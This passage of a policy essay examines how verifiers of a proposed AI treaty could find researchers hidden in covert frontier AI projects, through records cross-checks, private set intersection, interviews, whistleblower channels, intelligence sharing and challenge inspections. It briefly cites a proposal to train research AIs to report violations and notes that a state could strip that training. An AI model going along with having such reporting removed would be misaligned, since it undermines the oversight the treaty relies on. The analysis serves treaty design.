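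China would also have good reason to refuse, since a rival could learn from the list which people China values most. The United States would probably refuse a similar request for the names of AI researchers with security clearances, who have to report their foreign travel. Negotiators might get further by asking both states for totals first.

The travel controls also weaken another check, which is to look for researchers who have stopped travelling abroad. If a Chinese researcher who used to attend two foreign conferences a year stopped in 2024, an American analyst might reasonably have asked why. By late 2026 the most likely explanation was that the researcher had failed to get permission or hadn't bothered to apply. Foreign visa records still show who has stopped travelling, but the group now includes many people with ordinary jobs.

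### Five hundred false leads

Most researchers who become hard to trace have an innocent reason. Suppose a verifier tracks 5,000 researchers, and in one year 500 of them move to jobs that it can't confirm. They may have joined secretive start-ups, changed careers or gone home to look after a parent. Another 50 join a covert project. The verifier now has 550 people to investigate, of whom one in 11 has joined the project.

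A second check improves these odds. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of the people in the covert project and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first check, 40 real leads and 25 false ones remain, so more than six in ten are real. The second check also misses 10 members of the project, but this may not matter much, because one confirmed member could lead the verifier to the rest.

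If an analyst needs three days to investigate a lead, cutting the number of leads from 550 to 65 reduces the work from about seven years of one person's time to less than a year. It therefore makes sense to run quick checks on everyone first, such as a search of recent papers, and save slower ones for the people who remain.

These results get worse if both checks wrongly flag people for the same reason. Suppose 100 of the 500 innocent people have taken lawful but secret jobs, perhaps in signals intelligence. They have stopped publishing, their payroll files are sealed and their online profiles are blank, so the second check might flag 80 of them, along with 5 per cent of the other 400, or 20 people. The verifier would then have 100 false leads and 40 real ones, and the share of leads that are real would fall from 62 per cent to 29 per cent.

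Tracking more people would similarly increase the number of false leads for each real one. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people relevant to frontier development. If the verifier tracked 50,000 people and a tenth of them made innocent moves, it would start with 5,000 false leads alongside the same 50 real ones. After the second check, only about one lead in seven would be real.

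The test would work worst just after a treaty took effect. If the ban on restricted research pushed 3,000 of the original 5,000 researchers into new jobs that nobody had yet confirmed, only one lead in 61 would be real. The second check would leave 150 false leads and 40 real ones. The verifier could reduce the false leads by recording where people worked before the treaty began and by asking employers to confirm new hires as they arrive. The first year would still be a good time for a cheating state to move its staff.

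### Comparing lists without showing them

A cross-check usually requires one side to show its records to the other, which may be unacceptable if the records name intelligence officers or people a spy agency is watching. Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Some web browsers use related methods to check whether a user's password has leaked without learning the password.

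One version uses the fact that raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order. Suppose a verifier has a watch list of 60 people, and a state has a confidential list of 100 researchers in its security services.

1. Both sides use the same public formula to turn each name *x* into a number, *h(x)*.
2. The verifier picks a secret number *b*, computes *h(x)^b* for each of its 60 names, and sends the results to the state.
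3. The state picks its own secret number, *a*. It raises the verifier's 60 numbers to the power *a* and returns them in the same order. It also sends *h(y)^a* for each name *y* on its own list.
4. The verifier raises the state's 100 numbers to the power *b* and looks for matches.

Because (*h^a*)^*b* equals (*h^b*)^*a*, a name on both lists gives the same final number. The calculations use arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to the secret powers, and without those powers, neither side can test guesses at the other's names.

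If 48 numbers match, the verifier learns which 48 of its names are on the state's list and which 12 are not. It learns only the number of other people on the state's list, 52, and the state learns only that the verifier submitted 60 names. If the state shuffles the numbers before returning them, the verifier learns only how many match. That would suit the travel list, where the declaration would supply one set of names and the state could keep the other private.

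The matching is exact, which causes errors with real names. "Zhang Wei" is one of the most common names in China, and a different spelling or a wrong birth date produces a different number. The Russian hacker with two recorded birth dates would have counted as two people. The lists would need a shared identifier, such as a passport number, that the verifier may not have.

Both sides could also cheat. The verifier might submit 50,000 names to learn most of the state's list, so the rules would have to limit the size of each submission. The state might add thousands of names to its list so that everyone the verifier is watching would match. But the verifier sees the length of the list, and would notice if the number of security researchers had grown from 100 to 5,000. A state that added only the few dozen people it expected the verifier to be watching would be harder to catch. Requiring the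 state to deposit sealed entries before the comparison would at least stop it from changing them later.

No version of the method can prove that a list is complete, because it finds only names that both sides already have. Suppose a state has hidden 50 people and the verifier knows 20 of them. If the state guesses correctly which 20, it can declare them and leave out the other 30, and the comparison will show no gaps because those 30 are on neither list.

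When the comparison does find a gap, the verifier has to name the 12 missing people to ask about them. This would reveal to the state whom the verifier has been watching and perhaps how it found them. The verifier could mix in the names of people it already knows to be harmless, but that would trouble a larger number of innocent researchers.

### What tracking would do to researchers

A verifier would have to collect years of information about thousands of people to catch a few dozen. In the example above, 99 per cent of the 5,000 tracked researchers have nothing to do with a covert project, yet 500 of them come under suspicion in one year because they changed jobs. Some might be refused a visa or a grant without learning why.

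Mismatches in paperwork have already led to accusations in the United States. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, included cases against academics for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. The department ended the initiative the following month and acknowledged that the programme had helped create a perception that officials viewed people with family or ethnic ties to China differently. Cross-checks would carry the same risk, because travel to China or a Chinese co-author would be among the easiest things to search for.

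Governments could also use a treaty as an excuse to control scientists. A duty to monitor researchers' employment, like the one in Article IX of Scher and colleagues' draft, would give officials a respectable reason to hold someone's passport. China's controls arose without any treaty, and Bloomberg's account suggests they may harm the industry they are meant to protect, because engineers with international ambitions may go abroad earlier in their careers. Prior quotes Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks restricting skilled workers will do more damage than China's curbs on moving money.

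The least intrusive useful check is probably to confirm where experienced frontier researchers work. If the verifier followed 500 leading people instead of 5,000, and the same share moved for innocent reasons, only 50 would wrongly come under suspicion each year. This check would miss unknown graduates, but so would most of the other records. Tracking relatives or reading private messages would be much harder to justify, since most of what it revealed would have nothing to do with the treaty. If verifiers began to use family travel as a clue, states would also have another reason to restrict that travel.

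The parties could limit the harm by asking the state, instead of the individual, about anyone missing from the list, and by forbidding visa officers and police to use the data. They could also require the verifier to delete the records of people it had cleared, but this would weaken the check on early hiring, which needs records that go back many years. Keeping only a name, a date and an employer for each person would preserve most of the records' value without a full file on their travel and contacts.

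Intrusive tracking could also deter some of the verifier's best sources. A researcher who knows about a covert project is less likely to talk to an inspector if the government holds her passport and her children need its permission to leave the country.

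## Would interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence find people whom records miss?

A recent graduate who joins a covert project may leave no gap in any record, but colleagues, managers and relatives will know something about the new job. A verifier can interview these people, make it safer for them to come forward, or spy on the state. Baker, Kulp and colleagues call these methods personnel-based verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). All three rely on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret.

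### How much to expect

Scher lists eight ways of dealing with covert projects in rough order of priority. Whistleblowers come first, then two kinds of intelligence gathering (watching known targets and searching for unknown ones), then interviews. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be the most effective ways to detect a covert project, partly because governments already know how to use them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in less than a year, while most other methods needed years of research. Scher's ranking doesn't show how often the best methods would succeed, though.

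Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware, and the others are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own. But they rate the effectiveness of the three personnel-based layers as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a state needs and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues also consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which typically involve hundreds of people, so a team of 20 with 16 H100s is outside their scope.

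Harack and colleagues are the most pessimistic. An interview reveals a violation only if the person knows about it and either wants to talk or lies badly. A state can choose loyal people for secret work and keep them away from inspectors, and a legal duty to tell the truth doesn't change that. Their working assumption is therefore that whistleblower systems can help with academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects. They refer readers to the study by Baker and colleagues, then unpublished, for details.

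The table shows how the chance that at least one person reports a project within three years depends on how many people work on it and how loyal they are. It assumes that each person decides independently. The annual reporting rates per person are invented: 0.2 per cent for hand-picked loyalists, the 1 per cent used in earlier examples, and 3 per cent for staff who have a safe way to report.

| People who know | 0.2% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
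|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 14% | 37% |
| 20 | 11% | 45% | 84% |
| 150 | 59% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

Baker and colleagues mostly describe the cases in the table's bottom row, and Harack and colleagues those in the left-hand column. A small, loyal team is the hardest to find.

More people usually know about a secret project than work on it as researchers. Baker and colleagues include the officials who ordered the project, the staff who bought its chips, and the people who built and guard its data centre. Many of these people would still be involved if AI took over the research, so a whistleblower might expose a project even if no researchers were missing. Baker and colleagues also suggest training AI systems that do research to report violations. A state could remove that training, but whoever did so would then know about the violation.

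### Who could expose each route

| Route | Outsiders or minor participants who may know something | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Secret state employment | Former colleagues; the home employer of someone on secondment | They may know only that the person works for the government |
| Cover organisation | Honest staff in the same building; supposed customers | Most may believe the cover story |
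| Foreign and dual-national staff | Relatives and former employers abroad | Their government may approve of the work |
| Divided work | Dozens or hundreds of part-time contributors | Each may know only one piece |
| Early hiring | Whoever planned the team's later use | Until the work changes, there is no violation to report |

Foreign staff are again the easiest to find, as the exposure of Project Raven suggests. People hired years before the covered work begins are probably the hardest. A team can spend five years working only on machine translation, and its members will truthfully say so if interviewed during that time. Once the covered work begins, only the team and a few officials know about it, and the state has had five years to learn whom it can trust.

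Dividing a secret project among many people creates many witnesses who don't realize they have seen part of it. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees read the declarations about their own work so they can spot errors. Someone who wrote chip software for 15 hours a week could then point out that the declaration lists only seven. This is much more useful than asking her whether she knows of a secret frontier project, because she would honestly answer no.

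### Questions that lead to other people

Interviews with declared people can reveal the names of undeclared ones, even if the interviewees have nothing to confess. The verifier might ask who was on a team two years ago and where each of them went, who reviews the team's code, and who approves its requests for computing time, then compare the answers with the list. If the head of a team describes 12 members and the state has declared nine, the verifier can ask about the other three. If four team leaders report to a deputy director who isn't on the list, the state needs to explain the omission.

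Interviewing several people is more likely to reveal a hidden researcher than interviewing one. If the researcher used to work with eight people now on the list, and each has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning the missing colleague, the chance that at least one does is about 94 per cent. If the state coaches all eight and cuts each one's chance to 5 per cent, the overall chance falls to 34 per cent. The chance is zero for a graduate who never worked with anyone on the list.

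Most former colleagues who are named will have left for ordinary jobs, so a name alone doesn't prove that the state is hiding someone. But once someone is named, the state has to say where that person works, and the verifier can check the answer.

The state could send the verifier only some of the relevant staff, or even impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking people's publications, whether they know what their job requires, and whether the team is a normal size for its work. They add that members of an incomplete group could report the deception themselves. If three people were missing from a team of 12 that normally shares a room, the other nine could report it, but they couldn't report a separate unit they had never heard of.

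### Coaching and minders

Under Article IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the researcher's home state may oversee the American and Chinese interviews to prevent misconduct. An observer could stop an interviewer from trying to recruit the researcher or asking about unrelated military secrets. But the observer would also hear every answer, and a researcher might reasonably expect to be punished for an answer the state disliked.

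UN weapons inspectors faced this problem in Iraq. In November 2002 the Security Council gave them the right to the names of everyone who had worked on Iraq's banned weapons, and to interview people in private, in Iraq or abroad. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, reported in January 2003 that Iraq had supplied about 400 names. Earlier inspectors had known of more than 3,500 people. Blix's team had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and all had insisted on having an Iraqi official present. By 7 March, 10 of the 38 people asked had accepted the inspectors' terms.

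American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq, although the short list and the reluctant witnesses had looked like signs of concealment. A frightened scientist in a dictatorship may refuse a private interview even when there is nothing to hide.

Scher and Thiergart propose interviewing people in neutral locations and guaranteeing their safety. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow, agreed scope to protect other secrets, but a state that knows the questions in advance can rehearse the answers. A sensible compromise might be to agree on the topics but not the wording of the questions. Ten colleagues can memorise an official account of their team's purpose more easily than they can invent consistent answers about who sat next to whom and what broke last month.

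Scher also suggests funding research into better lie detection. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, although a 2003 review by the US National Research Council did not find the tests reliable for screening. A test that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 5,000 honest researchers would produce 250 false leads. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detection because governments could abuse it.

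### A safe way to report

Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues protects people who, in good faith, give the treaty organisation or any party credible information about a violation. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and family members at risk. States may not dismiss, prosecute, threaten or confine them, and non-disclosure agreements do not apply. The inspectorate would run confidential channels that allow anonymous reports, and states would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and documents for safe travel.

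Whistleblowers are hard to keep anonymous from a government. Encrypted messages don't protect someone whose computer the state has already compromised or whose desk is under a camera. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifier has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit would not reveal who had talked.

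Harack and colleagues describe a version that reveals even less. Each visitor would answer yes or no to a question about violations, and the verifier and the state would see only the combined result. If 200 people visited and three answered yes, the state could not tell which three, but it could still threaten all 200 beforehand or punish them all afterwards. The three yes answers might be mistakes, and they would not tell the verifier where to look. Both versions miss a covert team that the state never sends.

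Article X's rule on unfiltered sharing creates a more basic problem, because a Chinese researcher's report of a Chinese project would go to Beijing. Another clause protects the whistleblower's identity, but the report's content could reveal it. If only 20 people knew a reported fact, Beijing would have only 20 suspects. The draft allows the researcher to avoid this by going straight to the Americans, but Beijing would probably call that espionage.

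### Would the staff of a covert project use it?

Scher and colleagues expect that some people in a covert project would fear superintelligence, and moral concern seems to motivate most whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines a random sample from public lists of notable cases and finds that at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers acted for apparently moral reasons. Only 13 per cent reported anonymously, and 13 per cent received death threats.

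These figures may be a poor guide to a covert AI project. The lists contain only people who became known for speaking up, so they omit everyone who stayed silent and probably many who remained anonymous. A state would also avoid hiring researchers who worry about superintelligence. It could tell those it hires that its rival is cheating too, as the KGB told Biopreparat's staff, and a researcher who believes this will think that reporting the project would help the rival win.

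Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare secret frontier AI work a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, similarly ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration would give an engineer with doubts some protection, but it would mean little if staff believed that the leader making it had approved their project.

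Scher's model for paying whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty violation produces no fine to share, so governments would have to set the amount and decide who pays it. Baker and colleagues would have governments pay only after independent confirmation, to discourage invented accusations. But confirmation might require an inspection that the accused state can block. Scher and colleagues leave payment out of their draft and note that it may look like paying citizens to defect.

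Asylum for relatives probably matters more than money. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can silence people by privately threatening those close to them, which is very hard for outsiders to detect. The draft's travel documents would not help a family whose government stops it at the airport. The offer is most useful to someone who is already abroad with their family, and a state can make that rare by holding its researchers' passports. Still, Pasechnik's defection shows that one person with enough knowledge can change what other governments believe.

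### Intelligence that a state may not share

Spying needs no cooperation from the suspected state, but it is harder against AI research than against older weapons programmes, according to Scher, because data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that even a hidden facility with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out with full confidence, though it would be difficult to conceal. It recommends whistleblower programmes to complement other detection methods. A human source may be the only evidence of a small team.

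An inspectorate would need states to share intelligence as well as visa and sales records. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence creates risks for the agencies and the inspectors but is critical to effective verification.

A state may know about a violation and say nothing. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that governments often want to reveal such intelligence but fear exposing how they got it. If one of 20 people in a covert project is an American source, even a question about the right building could start a search for the informer. The United States might prefer to protect the source and keep learning about the project. Inspectors would then have no lead, and every other party would still think the list was complete.

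As a remedy, Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that can act on secret intelligence without circulating it. Using new data on intelligence disclosures and nuclear proliferation, they found that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA once it became better at protecting what they gave it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The arrangement also gave the states that supplied intelligence some subtle leverage. The draft AI treaty would rule out this remedy in the case where it matters most, because its inspectorate would have to show China whatever the United States supplied about China.

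A government that detects a violation may keep quiet to protect the treaty as well as its sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a rule, by showing that breaches are common and by making them look more threatening to other states. Governments that understand this publicise violations selectively. Washington might keep quiet about a small Chinese project if it thought the news would wreck a treaty that was restraining much larger projects.

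A personnel list can make it easier to raise a suspicion that comes from secret intelligence. If a secret source names a researcher, analysts can look for the same information in something they can safely disclose, such as an old paper or a conference programme. The United States could then cite that evidence, rather than the source, when asking why the researcher isn't on China's list.

### From a lead to an inspection

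If the United States learned that 30 undeclared researchers worked at an institute in Hangzhou, under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues it would first ask China for an explanation. If the answer was unconvincing, it could request a challenge inspection, which requires credible information and consensus in the treaty's Executive Council. The council would initially have two members, the United States and China. Neither the article on voting nor the one on inspections excludes the suspected state from the vote, so China could block the inspection by voting no.

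China could also reject inspectors, because both the inspected and the requesting party must approve them. If it agreed to the visit, it would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. During that time other parties could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. But China would have learned of the suspicion before the vote, so the staff could have left before anyone was watching. A suspected state outside the council might get much less warning.

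Refusing a visit is some evidence of guilt, but an honest state might refuse to protect a military secret. In an earlier example, finding an omission raised the estimated chance of a covert project from 10 per cent to 20. If 90 per cent of states with a project and 50 per cent of those without one would refuse a visit, a refusal would raise the estimate only from 20 per cent to about 31. The United States could still impose sanctions, and the draft allows sabotage or military action as a last resort. But the United States would have to choose among these without the inspection that might have settled whether the project existed.

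Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed its voting rule. Under Article IX of the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in that decision.

Scher wrote in June 2026 that no state had ever used even this stronger right. This does not mean that every party has complied. In April 2020 the convention's own investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin three years earlier, when Syria was already a member. States may hesitate to request an inspection because it can expose a source, invite a similar request in return, or find nothing. They would have the same reasons to hesitate under an AI treaty that removed the veto.

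The convention's rule would also be hard to copy in a council of two. If the suspected state could not vote, its rival alone would decide, and could direct all 20 of the yearly inspections that the draft allows in each country at military laboratories. Scher's 2026 paper suggests a better model, in which an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approves each search warrant. A judge could examine secret evidence without giving it to the suspected state, provided the treaty dropped its rule on unfiltered sharing.

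Twenty visits a year is enough to follow up a few strong leads, but not to inspect all 22 secretive start-ups that remained after the checks in an earlier example. Inspectors would also need different powers to find people. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a facility's staff, but the draft's article on challenge inspections mentions neither interviews nor identity checks, so inspectors in Hangzhou could count the chips without learning who works there.
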